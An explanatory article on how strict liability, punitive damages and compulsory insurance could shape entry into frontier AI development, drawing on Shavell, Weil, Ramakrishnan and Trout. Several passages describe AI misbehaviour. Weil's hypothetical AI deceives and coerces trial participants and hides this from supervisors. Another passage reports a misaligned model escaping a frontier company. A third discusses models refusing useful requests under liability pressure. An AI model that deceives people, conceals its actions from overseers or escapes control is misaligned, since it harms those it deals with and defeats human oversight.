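# Liability rules and compulsory insurance as barriers to frontier AI development

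## How liability and insurance rules can keep firms out of an industry

Liability law determines who pays when one party's activity injures another. Insurance rules can also require a firm to show, before it starts the activity, that it could pay. Scholars and legislators have proposed stricter versions of both for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability then available. They fear that such a model might cause a catastrophe and that its developer would escape most of the cost. The proposals include liability without proof of fault, damages beyond the victims' losses, and a legal duty to carry insurance. None of them caps the number of developers, but each can take a larger share of a poorly funded firm's money than of a rich one's, and so may change how many developers there are and which ones (the entry effect). Some writers see this as a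 benefit, some as a drawback, and some expect hardly any effect.

The argument rests on economics much older than the AI industry. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of it.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Under negligence, an injurer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives, as Shavell (2005) explains in the survey *Liability for Accidents*. Either rule can influence how carefully a firm works (its level of care) and how much of the work it does, if any (its level of activity).

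In a hypothetical industry, one accident would cause $20bn of harm, all of it to third parties. A firm that takes no precautions has a 0.5% chance of causing the accident in any year. Precautions costing $20m a year cut the chance to 0.1%. The expected harm is the harm multiplied by its probability, which gives the average yearly harm over a very long run. The table gives the yearly figures, with a firm's "cost" being its spending on precautions plus the damages it can expect to pay.

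| Per year | Without care | With care |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care | $0 | $20m |
| Expected harm to strangers | $100m | $20m |
| Total cost to society | $100m | $40m |
| Cost to a firm with $20bn, strict liability | $100m | $40m |
| Cost to a firm with $20bn, negligence | $100m | $20m |
| Cost to a firm with $1bn, strict liability | $5m | $21m |
| Cost to a firm with $1bn, negligence | $5m | $20m |

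Spending $20m on care is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by $80m. The activity therefore costs society at least $40m a year, and a firm should operate if it gains at least that much. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes this condition as g ≥ x* + p(x*)h, where g is the gain, x* is the level of care that minimizes the right-hand side, p(x*) is the probability of harm at that level, and h is the harm. Keeping a firm out is efficient when its gain is less than that sum.

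A firm with $20bn could pay for the whole accident, so it takes care under both rules. Under strict liability, it enters only if it earns at least $40m a year before the costs of care and liability, which is the test above. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing if the accident still happens, so it does not bear the remaining $20m of expected harm and enters if it earns more than $20m. A rich firm earning $30m would therefore enter under negligence, although it should stay out, as it would under strict liability. The result is general in Shavell's survey, where both rules lead firms that can pay to take the right care, but only strict liability produces the right amount of activity. Negligence is also harder for courts to apply, because they have to work out what proper care would have been and then find out what the firm did. The standard leaves out any precaution that a court cannot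 observe.

Punitive damages are damages beyond the victim's loss, meant to punish or deter. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, they are ordinarily justified if, and only if, an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If courts could trace the $20bn accident to the firm that caused it only half the time, a careful rich firm would expect to pay $10m a year for the remaining risk instead of $20m, and such a firm earning $35m would enter when it should not. Doubling the damages would correct this. American courts instead look for egregious behaviour, and the Supreme Court's test in effect limits punitive damages to ten times the compensation. Calandrillo (2010) thinks neither restriction makes economic sense.

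### The judgment-proof problem

All this assumes that the injurer can pay. A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it might owe, so liability beyond those assets does not deter it. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gave the first full analysis covering liability and insurance together. It starts from the point that an injurer with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a judgment of $100,000 than one of $30,000. In its industrial example, an electric utility with assets of $100m might build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions, because the utility itself can lose no more than $100m.

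Under strict liability, a firm in the invented industry with $1bn in assets takes too little care and enters too readily. If it is careless, it has a 0.5% chance each year of losing $1bn, an expected payment of $5m. If it is careful, it pays $20m a year for precautions and still has a 0.1% chance of losing everything, for a total expected cost of $21m. It therefore skips the precautions, which adds $80m a year to the expected harm society bears. With earnings of $30m, it keeps $25m after expected damages, so it enters the industry even though it imposes $100m of expected harm, most of which it will never pay for. Its presence leaves society $70m a year worse off. A $1bn firm earning $60m would make the same choices, at a net loss to society of $40m a year.

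Punitive damages add nothing to a firm's losses when the harm exceeds its assets, because a firm with $1bn loses $1bn whether the court awards $20bn or $200bn. They can increase such a firm's losses only in smaller accidents, where compensation alone would not use up its assets.

Negligence gives firms a slightly stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. A firm that takes proper care avoids liability altogether under negligence, but under strict liability it only becomes less likely to have to pay. Shavell therefore finds that firms start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence, which in the example is $4bn in assets, compared with $5bn under strict liability. Neither rule solves the entry problem. A firm with $10bn takes care under strict liability but expects to pay only $30m a year in care and damages, against a true cost of $40m, so some firms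 that should stay out still enter.

The consequence for competition is easy to miss. Under liability alone the careless $1bn firm operates at $5m a year and its careful $20bn rival at $40m. The poor firm has a $35m advantage because it is poor. Stricter liability, with nothing added, can therefore attract small judgment-proof firms into a dangerous trade, and it gives rich companies a reason to put the dangerous part of their business into a thinly funded subsidiary. Studies of environmental liability found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an article on insurance for frontier AI. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though it did not fund the research.)

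Young AI companies may lack the assets to pay for even fairly modest harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) concerns providers of automated legal services, often early-stage companies with limited funds. Such a company can serve thousands of users cheaply, and a systematic error in its product could cause far more damage than its assets would cover.

One complication to the theory that Trout reviews is that a firm that a disaster would bankrupt effectively gets a discount on precautions, because a court cannot take money the firm has already spent. The discount is trivial for rare disasters. In the example, a careful $1bn firm saves about $20,000 a year on its $20m of precautions.

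A more serious complication is that a bankrupt firm's owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If the owners of the $1bn firm expected future profits worth more than $4bn today, and an accident would wipe these out, they would take care after all. That might well describe a fast-growing technology company. But the economists Evans and Gilpatric, whose model Trout uses here, find that the effect reverses when the firm is more likely to fail because of poor business than because of an accident. Spending on safety then brings insolvency closer, and care falls below even what the simple judgment-proof account predicts. The fear of losing future profits also does not make owners take the strangers' losses into account when deciding whether to enter the industry.

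### What compulsory insurance changes

An insurer takes on a risk in return for a premium and pays claims up to a policy limit. A premium equal to the expected loss is "actuarially fair". Real premiums are higher, and the excess, called the loading, covers the insurer's costs, profit and uncertainty. It is simpler to leave the loading out at first, as Shavell does.

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If the $1bn firm insured against the full $20bn, 95% of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Shavell shows that a firm indifferent to risk will never buy such cover, and that a firm that dislikes risk will buy it only if its assets exceed a critical level. This is the reason for insurance mandates, which legally require firms to carry liability insurance of a stated kind and amount. The premium brings the expected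 losses forward, as Trout puts it, and spreads them over time. The firm therefore pays for the accident in instalments whether or not it happens, although it has no more assets to lose than before.

Suppose the law now requires every firm to insure the full $20bn, and that insurers can see whether a firm takes care. A careless firm pays a premium of $100m a year. A careful firm pays $20m and spends another $20m on care. The $1bn firm chooses care and faces a total cost of $40m a year, the same as its rich rival's cost and the cost to society. If it earns $30m a year, it stays out, which is better for society because its activity would cost more than it yields. If it earns $60m, it enters, takes care and keeps $20m, which is also society's gain. Under liability alone, the firm earning $60m would have entered without taking care and left society $40m a year worse off.

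Strict liability alone can draw poor firms into an industry, but if firms must also be insured or solvent, it prices out poor firms whose earnings don't cover the full cost of what they do. Its effect on the size of an industry therefore depends on whether it comes with such a requirement.

Lawmakers probably impose these requirements usually to make sure victims get paid. Shavell doubts that this is the best argument for them, because the courts are an expensive way to deliver money. He cites a 2002 survey in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out. He thinks the best justification for the requirements is the incentives they create.

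### When the rules exclude the wrong firm

The mandate correctly separated the $30m firm from the $60m firm because every assumption was favourable. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows where the mandate fails to separate them correctly.

**Loading.** If loading triples the premium, the careful firm pays $60m to its insurer and $20m for care, or $80m in total. The $60m firm then stays out, although its entry was worth $20m a year. It would stay out at any premium above twice the expected loss. For a risk with no loss record, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, loading could be large. Some of the loading pays for inspection and claims handling, so the true cost of insured entry is above $40m.

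Loading also falls unevenly across firms. Under the kind of law Shavell describes as typical, a firm may meet the requirement with its own assets, insurance or a mixture. The $20bn firm therefore buys no policy and its cost stays at $40m, while the $1bn firm pays close to $80m for the same work done with the same care.

A lower coverage requirement can help. With a requirement of $10bn and the same tripled premium rate, the careful $1bn firm would pay $30m to the insurer and $20m for care, and would face an expected loss of $1m from its own assets. The total is $51m, so the $60m firm enters and takes care, while the $30m firm still stays out. Shavell also concludes that the best requirement may well be lower than the possible harm, though he bases this on the other difficulties described below and does not consider loading.

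**Care that insurers cannot see.** If the insurer cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, a fully insured firm gains nothing from taking precautions, a problem economists call moral hazard. The insurer expects the firm to stop taking care and charges $100m, so the $60m firm stays out. Insurers can check hardware more easily than conduct. In 1986 Shavell gave the example of a utility whose insurer cannot judge how well it trains its operators, so being insured weakens its motive to train them.

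**Premiums can fall due before earnings arrive.** A firm with $15m in the bank and $60m of earnings due at the end of the year cannot pay a $40m premium in January unless it can borrow. In Shavell's basic model, this is the main way a mandate with fair premiums excludes people whose activity is worthwhile. The problem applies most naturally to individuals, whose gain may not be monetary (his example is driving a car). A firm's gains are monetary, so the problem disappears if it can borrow against them. Shavell concludes that full compulsory cover is desirable for such firms, provided that insurers can observe care. Insurers may find that hard, and a firm may struggle to borrow if lenders doubt its future profits.

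**Policy limits.** Shavell's model assumes that insurers will sell any amount of cover. If real insurers sell no more than $2bn, a firm with $1bn in assets cannot meet a $20bn requirement at any premium. The insurance mandate then becomes an asset requirement, because a firm must hold about $18bn of its own assets to meet it.

An explicit asset requirement, which admits only firms with a stated minimum of their own money, is blunter because it ignores earnings. A $20bn requirement excludes the $1bn firm earning $60m, and would still exclude it if it earned $600m. Shavell's 1986 paper gives a smaller example, a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring assets of $2m would exclude operators who could and would pay the $100,000.

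His 2005 analysis adds that the best asset requirement is always below the full harm. Lowering the requirement slightly from $20bn admits firms whose assets would cover almost all of the harm. These firms behave almost perfectly, and some of them are worth admitting. In the example, a $5bn requirement already ensures that every admitted firm takes care, though it wrongly admits some firms with earnings a little under $40m. He finds that some requirement is worth setting if the average firm would gain less than the expected harm of carelessness, here $100m. The analysis assumes that a firm's wealth is fixed and unrelated to its gains. But firms can hide assets from creditors, and they can also raise capital, so a high requirement keeps out fewer worthwhile firms than the analysis implies.

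Shavell finds that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement, because it admits poor firms that can afford their premiums and rewards them for caution. If insurers cannot observe care, either may be better. For example, a firm with $6bn in assets and $60m in earnings has enough to lose that it takes care without insurance, so it would be good to admit it, as a $5bn asset requirement would. If the firm must instead insure the full $20bn with an insurer that cannot monitor it, it stops taking care, faces a $100m premium and leaves the industry. Most such laws reduce this problem by letting the firm's own assets count toward the total, which keeps some of its money at risk.

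The case for asset and insurance requirements also depends on who the victims are. Shavell thinks the requirements tend to do more harm than good when the victims are a firm's own customers, because customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which already gives the firm a reason to make it safer. This argument is weaker for an automated legal service, whose users may not know the risk. The case for the requirements is strongest for strangers harmed by a catastrophe, because they never had a price to negotiate with the firm.

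Whether excluding a firm is a mistake also depends on the alternative. Shutting out the $1bn firm with $60m in earnings forgoes $20m a year compared with a well-functioning mandate, but saves $40m compared with liability alone, under which the firm would have entered and taken no care. An opponent and a supporter of insurance mandates can therefore both be right about the same firm, if the opponent has in mind a cheap policy it could have bought and the supporter has in mind the uninsured business it would have run. When applied to companies, the test also has the weakness of treating a firm's earnings as the whole gain. Earnings may understate the gain if customers get far more from a new product than they pay for it, and overstate it if much of the revenue has moved from a rival.

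## Proposals for strict liability and punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed changing American tort law to make AI companies pay for the risks they run as well as the injuries they cause. The main parts of his plan were still strict liability, punitive damages and a duty to carry insurance when Harvard College (2026) announced a talk by him in February 2026.

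Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) describes two features of current law that limit its ability to reduce AI risk. First, a victim has to prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Nobody yet knows which precautions make advanced AI reliably safe, and not building the system does not count as one. Second, the law faces an extreme form of the judgment-proof problem. Most of the expected harm may come from disasters after which nobody could collect full damages, because everyone was dead, the courts had stopped working, or the damages exceeded what the company and its insurers could pay. Weil calls such harm "practically non-compensable".

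Gabriel Weil is unsure how much harm a company could pay for. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, he estimated that the largest current insurance policies cover about $10bn, or roughly 1,000 deaths at $10m a life, although his paper assumed a limit of $1tn. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any company that proved it could insure more.

### Frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity

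Courts already apply strict liability to activities classed as "abnormally dangerous." Blasting is the familiar example, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* adds keeping a pet tiger. The category covers uncommon activities that carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil wants it to include training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals.

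A judge could make this change without new legislation, because the classification is a question of law. Weil considers it a modest step, but he told AXRP that courts are unlikely to take it until someone persuades them that the danger is real.

Often several companies will have worked on the system. One may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it. The victim could sue all three. Strict liability would apply to those whose own step was abnormally dangerous, and negligence would apply to the rest. Most states let a victim collect the whole award from any one defendant, who can then try to recover the others' shares from them. A rich developer could therefore end up paying for the mistakes of a poor company that built on its model.

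### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil's larger proposed change is to make developers pay in advance for disasters that no court could remedy afterwards. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The participants fall ill and sue. A system prepared to behave like this might instead have waited and done something far worse, and the people who deployed it could not have been confident that the harm would be this limited.

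*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives an example of how punitive damages could be calculated. If 100 participants each lose $100,000, ordinary compensation comes to $10m. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, the expected harm is $2bn. Divided among the participants, that would give each $20m in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

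The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected uncompensable harm from the developer's conduct. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation and CT is the total compensable harm, so the first fraction is the plaintiff's share of the ordinary damages. EP is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If halving the expected injury also halves the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If it cuts the catastrophic risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms.

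Even a tiny chance of human extinction has a very large expected cost. At $10m a life, about the figure American regulators use, the deaths of 8bn people would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that has an expected cost of $80bn, not counting people who might have been born later.

Suppose the system deceived 500 patients and its arithmetic errors cost 500 other customers money. Each person lost $100,000, so CT is $100m. Making the system honest would also have made a catastrophe less likely, while fixing its arithmetic would have done little to reduce that risk.

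| | Deceived patients | Customers hit by arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plaintiffs | 500 | 500 |
| Compensation each | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Elasticity (average 0.6) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Punitive damages each | $133m | $27m |
| Punitive damages for the group | $66.7bn | $13.3bn |

The groups' awards add up to $80bn. The elasticities are meant to ensure that the developer saves little by correcting the arithmetic and a great deal by making the system honest. A patient is paid more than 1,000 times the loss in order to deter, and Weil's paper considers putting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

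The award would still be $80bn if the injuries were smaller. If a single patient had lost $100,000 and nobody else had been harmed, that patient would receive all of it. A developer can avoid the award by reducing the catastrophic risk or by making sure that no small injury ever comes to court. Weil acknowledges that companies might remove every warning sign and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged, so he wants the formula to give heavy weight to the elasticities.

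He defines CT as the *expected* compensable harm, but then says that a court would mostly be adding up harm already done, since a system that failed this way would leave the market. The two measures differ greatly when injuries are uncertain. Suppose the $100m of injuries had only a 10% chance of happening. If CT is the harm done, the developer has a 10% chance of paying $80bn, so its expected payment is $8bn, a tenth of what it should be under the theory. If CT is the expected harm, here $10m, the plaintiffs would together receive $800bn. The developer's expected payment would then be the correct $80bn, but hardly any company could pay an $800bn award.

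### How a jury would arrive at the number

Weil would have specialists estimate N by testing models. For each route to a catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that it would take that route if it could. If a system has a 1% chance of being able to cause extinction and a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so if able, the combined probability is one in a million. The total expected harm across routes is a lower bound, because the testers will have missed some routes. The estimate must reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system, so the specialists may use the later injury to decide which routes to examine but should not use it to raise the probability of those routes.

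Experts disagree about these probabilities by factors of ten or more, and N changes in proportion. A probability of one in ten million would make the award $8bn, and one in 100,000 would make it $800bn. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk rests on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator would, after seeing how a real system failed. He also told AXRP that juries need only be right on average.

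That last point holds only for companies that can pay the high awards. Suppose the correct award is $20bn and juries are equally likely to award $5bn or $35bn. The average award is correct, but a developer with only $20bn would pay either $5bn or $20bn, an average of $12.5bn.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a version meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries. He called it "foom liability", after a slang word for an AI system improving itself very suddenly. As Weil and his interviewer describe it, Hanson listed features of an accident that point towards AI killing everyone, and damages equal the harm times a fixed multiplier raised to the power of the number of features present. If the multiplier were 3 (an invented figure), a developer would owe 81 times the harm for an accident with four features.

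Weil thinks this removes less discretion than it appears to, since a jury must still decide whether a partly self-improving system counts as self-improving. He also finds the formula arbitrary, because it weights every feature equally and is only loosely tied to the size of the risk. Still, he would welcome a mechanical formula that approximated his own, and he notes that a legislature could write one into a statute.

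The two proposals also differ on small accidents. Hanson's damages are a multiple of the harm done, so $100,000 of harm with four features would cost a company $8.1m. Under Weil's proposal, the company would pay for the full expected harm of the catastrophe it risked. Hanson's damages are therefore much easier for a small company to survive and for an insurer to price, but they can be far smaller than the expected harm.

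### Legal obstacles

Courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which Weil describes as a step beyond ordinary negligence. He would abolish that requirement because a careful company can also run a risk that compensation fails to cover. Courts have no precedent for basing punitive damages on a disaster that never happened. They could easily adopt strict liability for AI alone, but they would probably have to loosen the rules on punitive damages for all cases, which he thinks they are unlikely to do.

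The Supreme Court's tenfold limit, which rests on the Constitution's due process clause, is a further barrier. Punitive damages would have to be 200 times the compensation in Weil's clinical trial example and 800 times in his extinction example. A tenfold cap would allow $100m of the $2bn in the first case and $1bn of the $80bn in the second. Weil says that there are precedents for higher multiples and that a statute warning companies in advance might answer some of the Court's concern about fair notice, but no court has ruled on an award of this kind.

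Two smaller problems concern which harms a company is liable for. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost through a death, but nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who died. Taken literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive to sue. Weil doubts a court would go that far, but he would prefer a statute to correct the rule. The second problem is that a company is liable only for foreseeable harm. It is foreseeable in general terms that an AI system might act against its developer's intentions, but the exact way it injures someone almost never is, so liability depends heavily on how broadly judges frame the question.

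Legislatures could remove most of these obstacles before the first accident, whereas courts can announce a rule only by deciding a case. But Weil concedes that legislatures almost always limit liability when they reform tort law. He hopes that once politicians are considering a ban or a moratorium on larger models, making companies pay for harm will look mild.

### The case for keeping negligence

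Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School wants negligence to remain the main rule. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he notes that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung had argued in an earlier article, to which Weil was replying, that tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until the government regulates frontier AI directly. In their view, tort law adapts slowly, cannot deal with very large harms and cannot restrain a developer that misjudges its own risks.

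Weil replies that regulators are good at enforcing established safety practices, but nobody has established how to make highly capable AI safe. Regulators must know both how large the risks are and how to reduce them, whereas courts need to know only how large they are. Liability then gives the developer, which knows most about its own system, a reason to look for ways to reduce the risks. Weil would still keep some regulation, for instance to protect models from foreign governments' hackers.

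Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would bear all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit. A beginner might use a model's excellent programming lessons to steal from someone's crypto wallet, and he doubts that any court should make the developer pay for that. He also argues that a developer should not automatically pay when a medical model suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, because the developer would then make the model refuse too many useful requests.

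In the previous section's invented industry, a rich, careful firm faced a cost of $40m a year under strict liability and $20m under negligence. Suppose it earns $30m a year before these costs, and its customers gain another $20m that they don't pay for. Society gains $50m at a cost of $40m, so the firm should operate. But it would enter only under negligence, because its $30m wouldn't cover the $40m it faces under strict liability.

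Weil would pay for such benefits with subsidies and leave the full cost of harm with the developer. A subsidy could bring the firm in this example back. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change the decision whether a model should answer a particular request, because answering still adds to the developer's liability and refusing does not. He argues that only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would help, and thinks one is unlikely. His reply is persuasive about product design but weaker about whether a firm enters the market at all.

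Ramakrishnan also doubts that frontier development fits the abnormally dangerous category. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Under the current version of the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common use cannot qualify. As more developers build models with dangerous capabilities, frontier development becomes more common and the legal case for strict liability weakens. A legislature could override these limits, but it would still have to set a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Finding flaws in sophisticated computer code is less dangerous than attacking a power grid and more dangerous than finding flaws in simple code. Ramakrishnan thinks any line between them would depend on the same weighing of risks and benefits that negligence already requires.

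Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most directly about whether negligence covers the decision to build or release a model. Weil compares it to driving, where a court asks after an accident whether the driver was speeding but never whether the trip was worth making. In a 2026 manuscript, he argues that negligence therefore does not cover dangerous behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court has held, for example, that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In his view, a developer that defended itself by saying it could not reduce the danger would risk punitive damages.

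He found no AI case in which a developer had tried that defence. In each case, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. This is some evidence for his view, but the early lawsuits mostly concern chatbots and suicide. A jury might judge a model's release differently if the harm were new and the whole industry had been running the same risk.

Weil has a further argument for strict liability, that it encourages more safety research, which holds even if Ramakrishnan is right about release decisions. Negligence requires only the precautions that a court would call reasonable, which in practice are those already known. Under strict liability, a solvent developer gains from any new precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, so it has a reason to do safety research that no court would have demanded. Ramakrishnan's best replies concern evidence. Testing a model produces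 documents that plaintiffs can use, so both rules discourage it, but under negligence a record of careful testing also helps the defence. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, lets anyone run it and makes it harder for victims to prove which model an attacker used. This can help the developer avoid liability under either rule, but negligence adds the risk that a court will find the release careless.

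Negligence places an extra burden on victims, who must show that the developer's carelessness caused their injury. Weil thinks this will be hard because the systems are so opaque. Ramakrishnan responds that courts often relax the proof of causation when the carelessness is plain, and he would also let plaintiffs reach a jury by showing only an obvious malfunction. These changes would bring negligence closer to strict liability in ordinary cases. He still concludes that no liability rule is enough and that frontier AI urgently needs regulation before harm occurs.

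### Developers that could not pay

Ramakrishnan's last argument for negligence, taken from Shavell, is that it gives judgment-proof firms a slightly stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. He gives the example of a developer with $5bn whose model might cause $200bn of harm. A safety programme costing $10m would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, one costing $50m would cut it to 0.5%, and one costing $200m would cut it to 0.1%. The table adds each programme's cost to the damages the developer can expect to pay, given that it can pay at most $5bn. The last two columns differ in what the court regards as reasonable care.

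| Programme | Cost to society | Strict liability | Negligence, $50m programme enough | Negligence, $200m programme required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4bn | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| $10m | $2.01bn | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| $50m | $1.05bn | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| $200m | $400m | $205m | $200m | $200m |

The $200m programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer picks the $10m one. Under negligence it picks the $50m programme if that would meet the standard of care, but if the court requires the $200m programme, it spends only $10m and risks being held liable. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive programmes, but on these figures that is true only of the $50m one. A developer would need about $30bn in assets for the $200m programme to pay for itself under negligence, and $37.5bn under strict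 liability. Neither rule does much to deter entry, since a developer with $5bn in assets can spend $50m or $60m to run a business that costs society at least $400m.

Weil's punitive damages can do better here. If a near miss came to court, the developer would owe $2bn with the $10m programme and $200m with the $200m one. It could pay either sum, so its choice of programme would affect what it pays. Such awards, combined with strict liability, make the $200m programme the cheapest as long as the chance of a near miss is above about one in six, whichever programme the developer chooses. If a near miss is certain, the business costs the developer about $405m, close to its true cost.

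Near misses may be unlikely. A highly capable system might not misbehave until it could do terrible harm, and Weil says his scheme works badly if developers expect few warnings. But some warnings do occur. Ramakrishnan mentions the first known case in which a misaligned model, used internally at a frontier company, escaped and caused trouble outside.

For the largest risks, the awards become too large to collect. A one-in-16-million chance of extinction carries an expected harm of $5bn, so the award would take everything the $5bn developer has. If the developer raises the odds to one in a million, the award grows to $80bn, but the developer still loses only $5bn. Weil recognises this problem for a system with, say, a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, where he agrees the award would be too big, but for a small company the problem begins at far lower odds.

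He proposes an insurance requirement, the part of the plan that only a legislature could enact, to deal with developers that underrate the risk or expect no warnings. Companies would have to hold cover that grew with their systems' dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and as measured before deployment. They would then pay for the risk when they deployed a system, and the insurer would also judge that risk, more cautiously, because it loses money if it is too optimistic. He told AXRP that a regulator could set the amount by estimating the worst harm a system could do. Insurers that cap cover at $10bn still could not cover an extinction. A developer would not be allowed to deploy if it could neither find a policy it could afford nor persuade its investors to put up enough money to insure itself.

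## Proposals for compulsory catastrophe insurance and shared liability

Gabriel Weil proposes requiring developers to carry insurance, but he left much of the requirement's design open. Cristian Trout has worked on those details since 2024. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, and a legal duty to insure would probably bring such firms more business. He finished the research for his main article before he joined the company.

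### Strict, capped and exclusive liability

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a special rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define them by the amount of damage, how the system failed, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what was damaged, such as the power grid. The model's developer would be strictly liable for such an event and would have to insure against that liability. It could still argue that a claimant wrongly caused the loss or failed to limit it, but would lose most other defences. Trout based the outline on American nuclear power rules.

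Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, even if another company had adapted the model or put it to use. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent such harm at the lowest cost, especially as systems act with less supervision. Exclusive liability also lets the developer buy more cover. Suppose insurers will risk losing at most $6bn on one accident. If victims could sue the developer, its cloud provider and the company using the model, all three might claim at once, so insurers would have to divide the $6bn of cover among them instead of selling it all to the developer.

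This would help small companies that build products on other people's models, since no victim of a catastrophe could sue them. It would put more of the burden on anyone who wanted to train a frontier model. The help may be smaller than it looks. Exclusive liability usually governs only whom the victims can sue, and the developer generally remains free to recover money from other companies afterwards, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out. (That report has 37 contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, who do not all endorse every claim in it.)

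Trout would also cap liability, and he mentions $200bn as a level above which raising the cap would hardly make developers more careful. A developer's wealth already limits what it can pay, so a cap well above that wealth changes little. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, that liability above such a level would only make developers do less, and that AI may bring society benefits that developers cannot charge for. However, a cap gives up part of strict liability's advantage over negligence in controlling entry, because some developers will enter even though the harm they risk exceeds the value of their work.

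He has several reasons for making the insurance compulsory, including the judgment-proof problem. Another is that the leading developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose two developers could each earn $50m a year from a launch, and an accident would cost them $10bn. A developer that puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 expects to lose $1m a year to accidents, so it launches. One that puts the chance at 1 in 100 expects to lose $100m a year and holds back. The more optimistic developer gets the market even if its estimate is wrong. If both have to buy cover from the same insurer, the insurer's estimate also affects whether they launch. Compulsion also stops safer developers from staying out of the insurance pool, which would leave insurers with only the worst risks and push up premiums.

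Trout acknowledges that liability would create barriers to entry, but argues that AI development tends towards natural monopoly anyway, meaning a few large firms can serve the market more cheaply than many small ones. He also argues that a cap and a compulsory pool would keep premiums down. If he is wrong about natural monopoly, the barriers matter much more.

### A shallow mandate and a deep one

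In his December 2025 article, Trout compares two ways of writing an insurance mandate. They differ partly in how they treat captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. A firm with a captive in effect insures itself.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
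| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude such risks as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Who may insure | Any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with high ratings for financial strength, and no captives |

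Trout thinks the broad mandate would easily find insurers, because specialist firms would compete for a new market and its claims data. Some would charge too little, especially if the law accepted insurers of any financial strength. Most would set a rough price and wait for claims to show whether it was right. That can work for everyday errors, which happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, but not for a disaster that happens once. Insurers would exclude disasters from coverage if the law allowed it, and he concludes that the mandate would do little good.

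The broad mandate covers many more small companies but requires only a modest policy from each. The narrow mandate covers a handful of developers, so a challenger would come under it only on reaching the frontier and would then immediately need $2bn of cover. Trout suggests that if the law also applied to smaller developers, the required amount could rise with the scale of their activity.

A $2bn policy would do little by itself to solve the judgment-proof problem. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5bn in assets could cause $200bn of harm, and under strict liability it chose a $10m safety programme although a $200m one was best for society. If it also had to buy $2bn of cover, at a fair premium that fell if it took more care, it would bear the expected cost of $7bn of harm. The $10m programme would then cost it $80m a year in total and a $50m programme $85m, so it would still choose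 the $10m one. It would choose the $200m programme only with more than $32.5bn of cover.

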